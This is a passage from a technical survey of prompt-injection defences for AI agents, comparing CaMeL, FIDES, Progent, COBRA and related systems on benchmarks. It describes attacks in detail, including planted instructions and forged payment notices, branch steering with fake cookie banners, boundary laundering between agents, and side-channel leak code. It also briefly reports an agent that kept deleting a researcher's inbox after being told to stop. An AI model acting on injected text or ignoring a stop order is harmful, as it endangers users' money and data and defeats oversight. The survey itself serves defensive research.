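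A fixed program without policies is only a partial defence. In independent reruns reported in *The LLMbda Calculus*, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5 with the policies off. With them on, every attack failed, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks.

In the reruns, there was also a way around the fixed plan. A user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a loop that could call any of the tools, depending on the file's contents. Control-flow integrity gives little protection when the plan allows every action, and with policies off the attacker succeeded in two trials without anyone altering the program.

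### Leaks the records do not catch

A policy that checks values can miss information that leaks through the agent's behaviour, which is known as a side channel. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a simple case:

```
for i in range(secret): fetch("ping")
```

None of these requests contains the secret number, but anyone with access to the site's logs can count them. An error can leak information too. If a program fails only when a secret meets some condition, an observer waiting for its next request learns whether the condition was true. Each run leaks one bit, so an attacker who can cause many runs can collect many bits. A program's running time can reveal a secret in a similar way.

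Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working leaks, one through an indirect dependency and one through an error that an attacker triggers. The designers also discussed a leak through timing and concluded that their system "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks".

*PolicySniff* (2026) explains that CaMeL's strict mode addresses the first two of these examples by also tracking dependencies that arise from control flow. In the loop above, each request would carry the record of `secret` even though its text doesn't contain the number, so a policy could block it. The timing example needs a clock, which CaMeL's interpreter doesn't provide. Strict mode subjects more tool calls to restrictions, so it will probably also block or query more legitimate ones.

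*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, a system that checks an agent's program before it runs. The agent writes its code in Scala 3, a programming language whose compiler can verify what each piece of code is able to do. For example, the program won't compile if a function that processes secret data could print, write files or use the network. CaMeL instead tracks data while the program runs, and excludes user-defined functions and recursion to keep this manageable. TACIT allows both. The paper treats checks before and during the run as complementary.

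### Letting numbers and fixed choices through

Keeping all untrusted content from the privileged model makes some tasks almost impossible. An agent that fixes bugs needs the contents of the bug report, which anyone on the internet may have written. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) develops Willison's exception for fixed categories into a general method. The quarantined model may send the privileged model whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer wrote. It can combine several of these, but lists must be short because a long list of numbers could encode a sentence.

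Three agents were built this way, including a shopping agent and a calendar agent. The shopping agent has to judge products partly by their reviews, so its quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model receives only the median scores and the number of reviews. The calendar agent receives a list of time slots instead of the other person's emails.

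The bug-fixing agent is more elaborate. A quarantined agent studies the report and the code, and returns file numbers, line numbers and a bug type from a fixed list. A planner that has not seen the report explores a clean copy of the code around those lines and writes three possible repair plans in ordinary language. A quarantined judge, which has seen the report, returns the number of the best plan. The privileged agent then carries out that plan.

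| Agent | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The method reduces performance considerably when the task depends on details in the prose, but not measurably when a few numbers contain everything the task requires. Someone also has to design the fields for each application, and Jacob and colleagues needed a lot of testing to do this for the bug-fixing agent.

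The zeros cover only injected instructions, because Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead the agent with false information. A dishonest review can still receive a false score, although taking the median limits the effect of any one review. In the rent example, restricting the output to a number keeps out instructions, but the number could still be for the wrong account. Limiting the choice to the user's saved payees would protect against both kinds of attack.

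### When agents instruct other agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three CaMeL agents working together, with no policies in place. A coordinator passed work to two other agents, one with access to a database and one that could send messages. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the researchers planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

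The database agent and the coordinator both followed their plans. But the coordinator's program put the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as its user's request. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted text and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

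They also prove that the problem arises in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one tool that returns untrusted data, as long as the agents are flexible enough. Some user request will lead one agent to read that data and then write another agent an instruction that depends on it. The receiving agent's plan then depends on untrusted text, so the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity even if each agent has it.

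Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries the instruction, which the interpreter rejects if it depends on any tool's output. The other carries values that the receiving privileged model can't see, together with their records. The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Average attack success was 12.9 per cent with no defence, 0.2 per cent with separate CaMeL agents and zero with multi-CaMeL. Without any defence, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time on GPT-4.1 but never on GPT-5.5, so these fixed attacks are a poor measure of what the architecture adds for the newest models.

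### Agents that operate a screen

A fixed plan seems least suited to an agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally looks at the screen again before every action. A tool for sending email has a clear meaning, but a click at certain coordinates may open a tab or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) found that screens are more predictable than they appear. In its system, CaMeL-NOVA, a privileged model writes a plan with branches for the situations it expects. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen, and another model call checks the description against a prediction, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and returns true or false. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared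 with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

The researchers tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the system retained 57 per cent of the undefended agent's performance when it could try five plans per task, but only 28 per cent when it could try one. A small open model completed 29.0 per cent of tasks within the system and 24.4 per cent on its own, though within the system it had a stronger model as planner and up to three attempts.

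An attacker can exploit the plan's many branches. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertising banner. Since the plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. In branch steering, as they call it, the attacker gives the agent a false view of the screen so that it takes a branch that already exists, without injecting an instruction. Comparing the picture of the page with its underlying code stopped some versions of the attack and missed others. Using a second model as a checker didn't reliably stop it either.

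In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a benchmark they built. Of 74 attacks, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 against CaMeL-NOVA, so a fixed plan alone made almost no difference. Before the agent looks at the screen, their own system, COBRA, sets which sites each branch may contact, which operations it may perform there and which values it may send. Because a click has no fixed meaning, COBRA checks the web requests and tool calls it produces. None of the benchmark's 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97 per cent of CaMeL-NOVA's utility on the same tasks without an attack.

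The privileged model writes the limits and can get them wrong. In a check of 30 cases, it made one set too strict and one too loose. COBRA also needs an approved description of each site's operations. Without one, it can restrict only which sites the agent visits, and on another benchmark all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. COBRA can't check a value that never appears in a request, such as a total price that the shop displays but the browser doesn't send.

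If a task needs a critical value that neither the user nor an approved source has supplied, COBRA has the agent ask for it before opening anything. The researchers tried this on 11 tasks with a simulated user. When the user supplied the value, the agent completed 10 of the 11 tasks in the runs without an attack. When the user told it to use the record on file, it stopped every time without finishing. No attack succeeded in either case. In attack B, an agent like this would not pay the rent into the stranger's account, but its user might have to find the landlord's account number without its help.

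## Third view: label the data and check the labels before acting

On the third view, an agent may plan as it goes, reading each result before it chooses the next step, provided that every piece of data carries a label and ordinary code checks the labels before a consequential action. An email may fool the model completely, but the payment the model then proposes carries the email's label, and the check stops it. On this view, COBRA is too restrictive, because its agent settles what it needs before it looks at anything and so may have to ask its user for the landlord's account number.

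CaMeL already keeps such a record for each value in a fixed program. Here the model's own context has a label too, so the plan doesn't have to be fixed.

### How labels combine

The simplest scheme, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* sets it out, gives each piece of data two marks. One is for integrity, trusted or untrusted, and the other is for secrecy, public or secret. Each pair has an order, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to":

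trusted ⊑ untrusted  and  public ⊑ secret

Trusted data may go anywhere that untrusted data may go, but not the other way round. Public data may likewise go where secrets may go. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive mark of each kind. This operation is the join, written ⊔:

(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

Text that draws on both the user's bank statement and a stranger's web page is labelled both secret and untrusted. Dorothy Denning described this way of ordering labels, called a lattice, in 1976.

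The context starts as trusted and public, and each result that enters it can raise its label:

new context label = old context label ⊔ label of the result

Everything the model writes next, including its tool calls, gets the context's label, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context the model used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls more precise tracking through a model an open problem.

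Before a tool call, the code checks one or both of two conditions. For a consequential action, the join of the labels on the call and all its arguments must be trusted. For a call that sends data out, everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it:

recipients ⊆ permitted readers of the data

The second condition needs a list of permitted readers instead of the single label "secret". When two sources are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text made from both. This condition doesn't stop an injected instruction from causing a tool call, but it limits where the user's data can go.

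Here is the rent payment with an ordinary agent loop and these labels:

| Step | Attack A | Attack B | Label of the new text | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | "Pay the rent" | "Pay the rent" | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The agent searches the mailbox | It finds a hidden instruction to pay a stranger | It finds a forged notice with the stranger's account number | untrusted, secret | untrusted, secret |
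| The model proposes a payment | An extra payment to the stranger | The rent, to the stranger's account | untrusted, secret | untrusted, secret |
| Code checks the payment | It stops the call, which is untrusted | It stops the call, which is untrusted | none | untrusted, secret |

As in CaMeL, the check treats the two attacks alike.

### Non-interference, and why labels creep

The strongest guarantee such a system can offer is non-interference, which means that untrusted inputs have no effect at all on trusted outputs. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, state it for an agent's actions. Let D₁ and D₂ be two versions of all the data the agent could read, identical in everything trusted and different in any way at all in the rest. Then for every request and every sequence of steps,

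Pr(steps | request, D₁) = Pr(steps | request, D₂)

In the rent example, the agent would be equally likely to make a given series of calls whether the stranger sent an attack, a recipe or nothing. The text that passes through those calls could still differ.

Anything close to this makes an ordinary agent much less useful. Suppose that in the third row of the table the model had ignored the stranger and proposed paying the landlord's saved account. The code would have stopped that payment too, because the model chose it after reading the mailbox. A join can make a label more restrictive but never less, so after one untrusted read, everything the model produces is labelled untrusted, a problem researchers call label creep. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, adding labels and checks to an ordinary agent on GPT-4o cut the share of tasks it completed from 98.8 to 37.5 per cent, with no attacker present.

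In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the structure of agent systems to find out how much good design could help. System size and tool allocation strongly affected how far labels spread, but no design fully prevented the loss. They conclude that systems also need a way to lower labels deliberately.

### FIDES: hide the result, keep the context clean

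The best-known answer to label creep is FIDES, a planner that Microsoft researchers present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the context. It shows the model any field that would leave the context's label unchanged. It stores every other field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. In a list of emails, the model might see the dates and senders, but a name such as `#read_emails_0.body` in place of the text.

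Willison's dual-model design hides all untrusted text, whereas FIDES hides only what would taint the context, so the model can still plan around the rest. The model can do three things with a variable:

- It can pass the variable to a tool. Code then substitutes the contents, which keep their own label. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient for a message while accepting an untrusted body.
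- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents. The answer goes into a new variable, with the joined label of everything that went into it.
- It can inspect the variable, which puts the contents into the context and raises the context's label.

Inspecting an answer would bring back label creep, so FIDES also records how much information an answer can carry. The planner can require a true-or-false value or a choice from a fixed list, much like the agents Jacob and colleagues built. FIDES includes this type in the label, ranking true-or-false below a list and a list below free text. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of the last three emails proposes a meeting. The quarantined model returns true or false, the planner inspects that bit, and a policy may let the planner continue. A second query extracts the meeting details into a variable, which goes straight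 to the calendar tool.

In the rent example, a policy that requires a trusted account but accepts an untrusted amount would stop both attacks and still allow payment to the landlord's saved account.

With its policies on, FIDES let through no genuine attack on AgentDojo. The benchmark counted three, which the researchers attribute to its scoring. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent, so hiding text does much of the work and the checks do the rest. The next table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, on GPT-4o:

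| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers part of the performance lost to label creep in every group of tasks except travel. Most travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaks, so the ordinary agent loses no performance there, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoner, FIDES's travel score rose to 68 per cent. Some of the remaining failures are intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. The tests left out typed answers because few AgentDojo tasks need them, so the results give no evidence about the one-bit rule.

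### Other ways to slow the creep

Wu and colleagues' system, which predates FIDES, labels each item in a result separately. In their example, the user wants the system to tell the manager if any emailed budget exceeds $1,000, and a search finds two budgets from coworkers and a message from a stranger. The planner receives the two budgets, $724 and $1,024, and can decide to write to the manager. A monitor withholds the stranger's message, so the planner's context never becomes untrusted.

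No attack in the InjecAgent benchmark succeeded against Wu and colleagues' system with any of four models, while 17 to 52 per cent of the basic attacks succeeded against ordinary agents. But Wu's team labelled every tool output in that test as untrusted, so the planner saw none of them, and they measured usefulness on other tasks. The FIDES researchers also object that the system as implemented lets untrusted data influence the plan indirectly, despite its security proof. For example, an outsider's text might make a step fail, which would cause the planner to write a new one.

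*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that a model usually needs only a little of what it has read. Before each step, a screener selects the parts of the context that matter for that step. The screener is either a second model or a small network trained on attention scores, which estimate how much each input word affects the output. The system combines the labels of the selected parts, then hides everything with a label more restrictive than the combined one before the agent's model runs. If the agent has read a newsletter and the user then asks it to pay a saved payee, the system hides the newsletter from the model and treats the payment as trusted.

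The blanking makes this safe. If the screener wrongly dismisses an untrusted email, the model can no longer see it, so the email can't influence the model unnoticed. The mistake reduces utility instead. When a call still fails the check, RTBAS asks the user. In the AgentDojo tests, which skipped such calls, it stopped every attack that broke its policy. Utility without an attack fell by about 10 per cent when a model did the screening, and the agent completed only 22 per cent of Slack tasks. Running time on the banking tasks roughly doubled.

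*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method. It looks for a smaller set of inputs that gives an equally useful answer, generates the answer again from that set alone, and labels it according to those inputs. Zhong and colleagues estimate that this takes 16 to 64 extra model calls with four to six label levels. They add that the method labels only the final response, so it can't yet govern an agent's tool calls.

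*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) confines the taint to a subagent. The subagent may read untrusted data and still call whatever tools its raised label permits, and the main agent's label rises only if it opens the subagent's result. *GIF* (2026) would replace yes-or-no labels with an estimate of how much a small change to each stretch of input would shift the model's output, so that a policy could ignore weak influences. That should allow many harmless actions that yes-or-no labels would block, but someone has to set the threshold for acceptable influence.

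### What explicit labels miss

For secrecy, FIDES guarantees only that secret data doesn't flow directly into a public place, a property called explicit secrecy. An agent can still reveal a secret through its choice of actions, as with the side channels in CaMeL. For example, it might look up a clinic's opening hours only if a medical file mentions a certain illness. FIDES's designers left this gap deliberately because they consider full non-interference too strict to be usable. It would in effect forbid any publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret.

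*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) suggests that the gap is wide. FIDES missed 23 of the 40 scenarios where data affected an action only through a decision. It also raised 94 false alarms in the 140 scenarios where nothing flowed from the source to the action. The researchers designed these scenarios alongside their own detector, which made four mistakes across all 180, so the comparison may favour it. Still, the results show that labels in the same system can be too broad in some cases and too narrow in others.

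The standard remedy, which CaMeL's strict mode also uses, is a label for the program's current position. *SPA* (2026) gives every step inside a branch the label of the data that decided the branch, joined with the labels of the step's own inputs. The clinic lookup would then count as secret. Even this can fail if the system updates labels only on the branch that actually runs:

```
rich = True
other = True
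if balance > threshold: other = False
if other: rich = False
if rich: send_email("rich")
```

When the balance is high, `other` becomes false and takes the secret label. The program then skips the fourth line, so `rich` keeps its public label and the email goes out. When the balance is low, no email goes out. The recipient therefore learns whether the balance is high, although every label looked correct. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s, and *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports it in CaMeL.

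They propose to rule out such gaps by proof. Their LLMbda calculus is a small formal language for writing agents. Besides ordinary computation, a program can send text to a model, receive the reply, run that reply as code, copy a conversation for temporary use, or clear it. A program can set up a quarantined model with these same operations, by copying the conversation, clearing the copy and putting the untrusted text there. Every value and conversation has a label. If a secret decided which branch the program is running, the program stops if it tries to write to a public conversation.

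The researchers prove non-interference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. Because a model's replies are random, the theorem compares probabilities. It also allows a secret to affect whether the program finishes, since stopping at a forbidden write can reveal a bit of information. A computer has checked the proofs in the proof language Lean, and the theorems describe the actual program that calls the model. The theorems do not cover data that arrives with the wrong label.

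A useful agent also needs exceptions, so the language has an explicit `endorse` operation that marks untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem states that no use of `endorse` can expose a secret. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori this way and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75 per cent of them with its checks on, compared with 37.5 per cent for CaMeL with its policies on. The suite has only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the percentages are rough. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

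Both successful attacks resembled attack B. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file. Randori's planning model endorses data in the plan it writes, before it reads anything from outside, so an attacker can't request an endorsement. But in these runs it had endorsed the file's contents in advance, whatever they were. Without `endorse` the attack failed, but the agent could no longer carry out genuine requests of that kind, and its score with another model fell from 75 to 62.5 per cent.

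### Where the first label comes from

Every theorem above assumes that the initial labels are right. Somebody has to label every field of every tool, marking an email's body as untrusted, for example, and a bank's own records as trusted. Zhong and colleagues expect developers to do most of this work.

The published tests make labelling look easier than it is. The FIDES evaluation marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a real developer doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use. This method left the amounts of bank transfers trusted. In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if it noticed a suspicious transaction, and it did so after seeing only a large amount, with the descriptions hidden. The decision counted as trusted, even though anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount. RTBAS had a similar problem in one AgentDojo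 case, where it didn't track the injected text because the passage containing it was labelled as the user's own writing.

Identity checks can support some labels. A mail server can verify that a message came from the landlord's domain, which would expose many forgeries in attack B, but not a message sent from the landlord's hacked account. The FIDES paper also mentions upgrading a document to trusted once an injection detector has passed it, though the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the detector.

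The systems also differ in how they treat unlabelled data. Wu and colleagues treat unknown sources as untrusted. RTBAS and the LLMbda calculus treat unlabelled data as trusted and public. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents that stores a label with each file, leaves the default to whoever configures it. Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for permission over exclusion supports treating unlabelled data as untrusted, because a forgotten label then blocks a legitimate task instead of creating a vulnerability.

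### PACE: check what the user authorised as well

In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept that labels can't follow everything that happens inside a model and its tools. Their system keeps a graph of the flows it can observe, such as which tool result supplied which argument, and runs two checks just before each tool call. The origin check looks for a path from untrusted or protected data to a harmful effect and proposes a way to cut it, usually by blocking the call. The authority check compares the call's effects with permissions that the system derives from the user's request alone, so nothing the model reads or writes can widen them.

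Li and colleagues prove that a certified cut removes the recorded paths, but they don't claim non-interference. For example, the graph can fail to track text that the model has paraphrased or translated. The version they tested also differs from the one in their proof, because it may restore a call that the origin check blocked if the authority check approves it. The proof about paths doesn't cover restored calls.

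That version had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons across eight benchmarks. It was not uniformly strong, since the worst group of AgentDojo attacks still succeeded 8 per cent of the time on an OpenAI model. To separate the contributions of the two checks, the researchers switched them on and off over a smaller set of cases with the model Qwen-3.8-27B:

| Defence | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDojo, utility | AgentDyn, attack success | AgentDyn, utility |
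|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Origin check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Authority check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full system | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The origin check alone blocked the attacks because it blocked nearly everything, an extreme case of label creep. The authority check gave almost the same protection and kept most of the utility on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, where outside data is supposed to influence the next step, even the full system lost half the tasks.

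## Fourth view: limit what the agent may do, whatever it has read

PACE's authority check uses only permissions derived from the user's request, so it needs no labels. Proponents of the fourth view build the whole defence on such limits. They assume that some injection will eventually fool the model, and they try to ensure that it can then do little damage.

OpenAI now makes this argument about its own products. Fortune (2025) quoted a company blog post that compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and called it unlikely ever to be fully "solved". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a plausible story manipulates the victim. One email from 2025 posed as a follow-up to a restructuring meeting and claimed that the reader's assistant was authorised to submit an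 employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". It worked half the time in testing. A filter has to recognise a lie to catch such a message, often without the context it needs.

Customers sometimes deceive human employees who can grant refunds, so companies use software to cap the refunds. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a company would place on a person in the agent's position, and placing the same ones on the agent. In ChatGPT, for example, a mechanism called Safe Url checks whether the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission.

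Such limits also help when nobody is attacking. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop. Agents also tend to use more privileges than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30 per cent of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to treat the stronger tool as a last resort, but a limit outside the model works whether or not that training succeeds.

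### Two coarse rules

The simplest limits restrict which powers an agent may combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that tells such an agent to fetch the private data and send it to him. This limit rules out, for example, a GitHub connector that could read both public issues, which anybody can file, and the user's private repositories, and could publish what it found in a pull request. A user can also create the same combination by accident from three tools that look harmless, and no vendor can prevent that.

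The trifecta is a rule about data theft, but an agent with a web browser and a wallet could obey a page's demand for payment without accessing private data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening two of the three conditions. Under this rule, until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should do no more than two of the following in one session: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change anything or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, usually by requiring a person's approval.

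Meta's example of a forbidden design is Email-Bot, which reads all incoming mail, can search the whole inbox and sends replies on its own. A spam message could contain instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. The bot's developer can restrict it to mail from trusted senders, run it without real private data, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient.

The rent assistant breaks the same rule. It needs access to the bank account, and even if it reads only the landlord's mail, a malicious message from the landlord's hacked account could still reach it. That leaves restricting its payments to approved payees or having the user confirm each payment. But a list of approved payees is a finer kind of rule, because it restricts the arguments of a tool call as well as the choice of tools.

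Meta calls its rule a supplement to least privilege and says the rule doesn't protect against excessive privileges or the agent's own mistakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes least privilege its first principle for agents and calls for their permissions to change with the current task. Ordinary login credentials are poorly suited to this. For example, one common type of GitHub token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of them with write access, in every repository the user can access.

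### Progent: a rule for each tool

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, introduced, checks every tool call against a list of rules. A policy for the rent could look like this, in slightly simplified notation:

```
allow search_mailbox when { true }
allow send_money when { recipient == LANDLORD and amount <= 1200 },
    fallback return "Payment not allowed"
```

LANDLORD stands for the landlord's saved account number. When the agent proposes a tool call, ordinary code collects the rules for that tool and checks the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them. If no rule matches, the code blocks the call. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. By default, the message explains the refusal and repeats the user's task so the agent can continue.

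A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. As the agent learns more, the model may propose a new policy, and for that it reads tool results that a stranger may have written. Code therefore compares the two policies before the new one takes effect. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ applies automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

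An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks that P′ allows no call that P would block. Lowering the rent limit from $1,200 to $1,000 passes this check. Adding a second payee fails it, so that change needs approval. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow unless someone agrees. On AgentDojo, 6 per cent of the proposed updates needed approval.

Progent can be added to existing agents. Developers can build it in as a library, or users can run it as a proxy by routing the agent's connections to its model and tools through Progent, without changing the agent's code. The proxy can't check built-in tools that don't use those connections. By contrast, CaMeL, FIDES and the dual-model design all require developers to rebuild the agent or adopt a new planner, according to a comparison by Narisetty and colleagues.

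Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, both as the agent and as the writer of the policies:

| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every extension approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a careful person reviewing the first policy and every extension | 0% |

The agent completed about as many tasks as before. The much-quoted fall in attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent shows that the model writing the policies rarely permitted what these attackers wanted. It is little evidence of how well the solver works, because the solver's verdict made no difference in that setting. The zero success rate depends on an ideal reviewer, who never lets the agent pay just anyone and always notices a malicious address. The evaluation also left out two attacks that only promote a particular hotel,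 which Progent isn't meant to stop.

Progent also reduced attack success from 4.8 to 0.3 per cent when the agent was Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. It held up in a small independent test too (see *Whether the defences hold when the attacker adapts to them*).

### What the policy writer may read

Progent lets its policy model read untrusted text and relies on the solver to contain the consequences. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, which never shows that text to the policy model. The agent reads everything, but a separate model writes the policy from the user's request and context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's contacts and file names. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy model let the agent send email only from the user, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line,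 and allowed no deletions. It gave a reason for each rule so that a person could audit it.

An agent with Conseca completed an average of 12.0 out of 20 office tasks, compared with 14.0 when it had no policy. With a fixed policy that blocked all changes, it completed none. The security test used only one planted email, which asked the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. An attacker might also be able to insert an instruction through the trusted context, since an email address is long enough to hold one.

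*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plans the agent's tool calls in advance but allows some departures from the plan. Before the agent reads anything, a model lists the tools it should need, in order, with a checklist for their arguments. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London, an injected request for one from London to New York uses a permitted tool but fails the checklist. When the agent departs from the plan, DRIFT allows calls that only read. For calls that change data or affect other people, a model judges whether they fit the user's intention and refers doubtful ones to the user. Before each tool result enters the agent's memory, another model deletes any instructions in it that conflict with the user's request.

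On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the fixed plan alone cut attack success from 30.7 to 2.1 per cent, but it also cut utility from 63.6 to 43.2 per cent. Allowing departures from the plan raised utility to 58.5 per cent and attack success to 5.4 per cent. Adding the deletion step lowered attack success to 1.4 per cent and utility to 57.3 per cent. DRIFT's flexibility comes from models that judge text, and Shi and colleagues object that no deterministic check backs up their judgements. Letting the agent read without checks is also risky. Willison notes that any web request can carry stolen data out, so a tool that fetches pages can do harm even if it changes nothing.

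*IsolateGPT* (2024) instead runs each application in isolation and requires the user to confirm any communication between applications and any irreversible action. A malicious email could take over the part of the assistant that handles mail, but that part would need the user's consent to send a message to the banking part.

The newest proposal borrows from the third view. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue that permission for an action should depend on the task and on where each part of the action came from. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and create an issue in a named GitHub repository. The agent may use content from the PDFs to fill in the spreadsheet and write the issue, but only the user may supply the repository name. This rule prevents hidden text from sending the issue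 to another repository, and it also prevents the agent from mistaking a table heading for the repository name and using it.

IntentCap, a system by Zheng and colleagues, assigns every field of a permission to one of four sources: the user, the workflow instructions, the tool's definition, or the results observed at run time. A model proposes a short-lived permission, and ordinary code checks that each field has the right source and that nothing exceeds what the user authorised. In a replay of 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, the checker accepted no unsafe events. When the researchers merged the four sources into a single trusted source, it accepted 94 per cent of the events it should have refused. These replays tested the checker, not a working agent, and the researchers have not yet tested it against adaptive attacks.

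### A fixed payee and an open one

How much a policy protects the rent depends mostly on whether it names the payee:

| Policy | Attack A: an extra payment to the stranger | Attack B: the rent, to the stranger's account |
|---|---|---|
| Only the landlord's saved account, up to $1,200 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Any payee, one payment of up to $1,200 | Goes through if the agent makes it before paying the rent | Goes through |
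| Any payee, up to $1,200 per payment | Goes through, as often as the agent tries | Goes through |

The user only said "pay the rent". Those words and a list of tools don't include the landlord's account, so a model that writes the policy from them must either allow payments to anyone or forbid payments for now. Conseca's approach suggests solving this by treating the user's saved payees as trusted context.

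If the first policy leaves the payee open, Progent's check on updates can make attack B worse. Suppose the agent finds the forged notice, and the policy model proposes to allow payments only to the account named there. The new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, so it takes effect without approval. The agent can now pay the stranger but not the landlord. If the first policy had forbidden all payments, the same proposal would have counted as an extension and gone to the user, so the protection this check gives depends on the first policy.

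### Who writes the policy

Developers know their tools but don't know what task the agent will be given. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), much of the research sets permissions for a whole product rather than for each user. The results for Conseca show that a fixed policy can be too strict or too loose. The strict one made the agent useless, while a permissive one that forbade only deletions let it forward mail when it shouldn't have.

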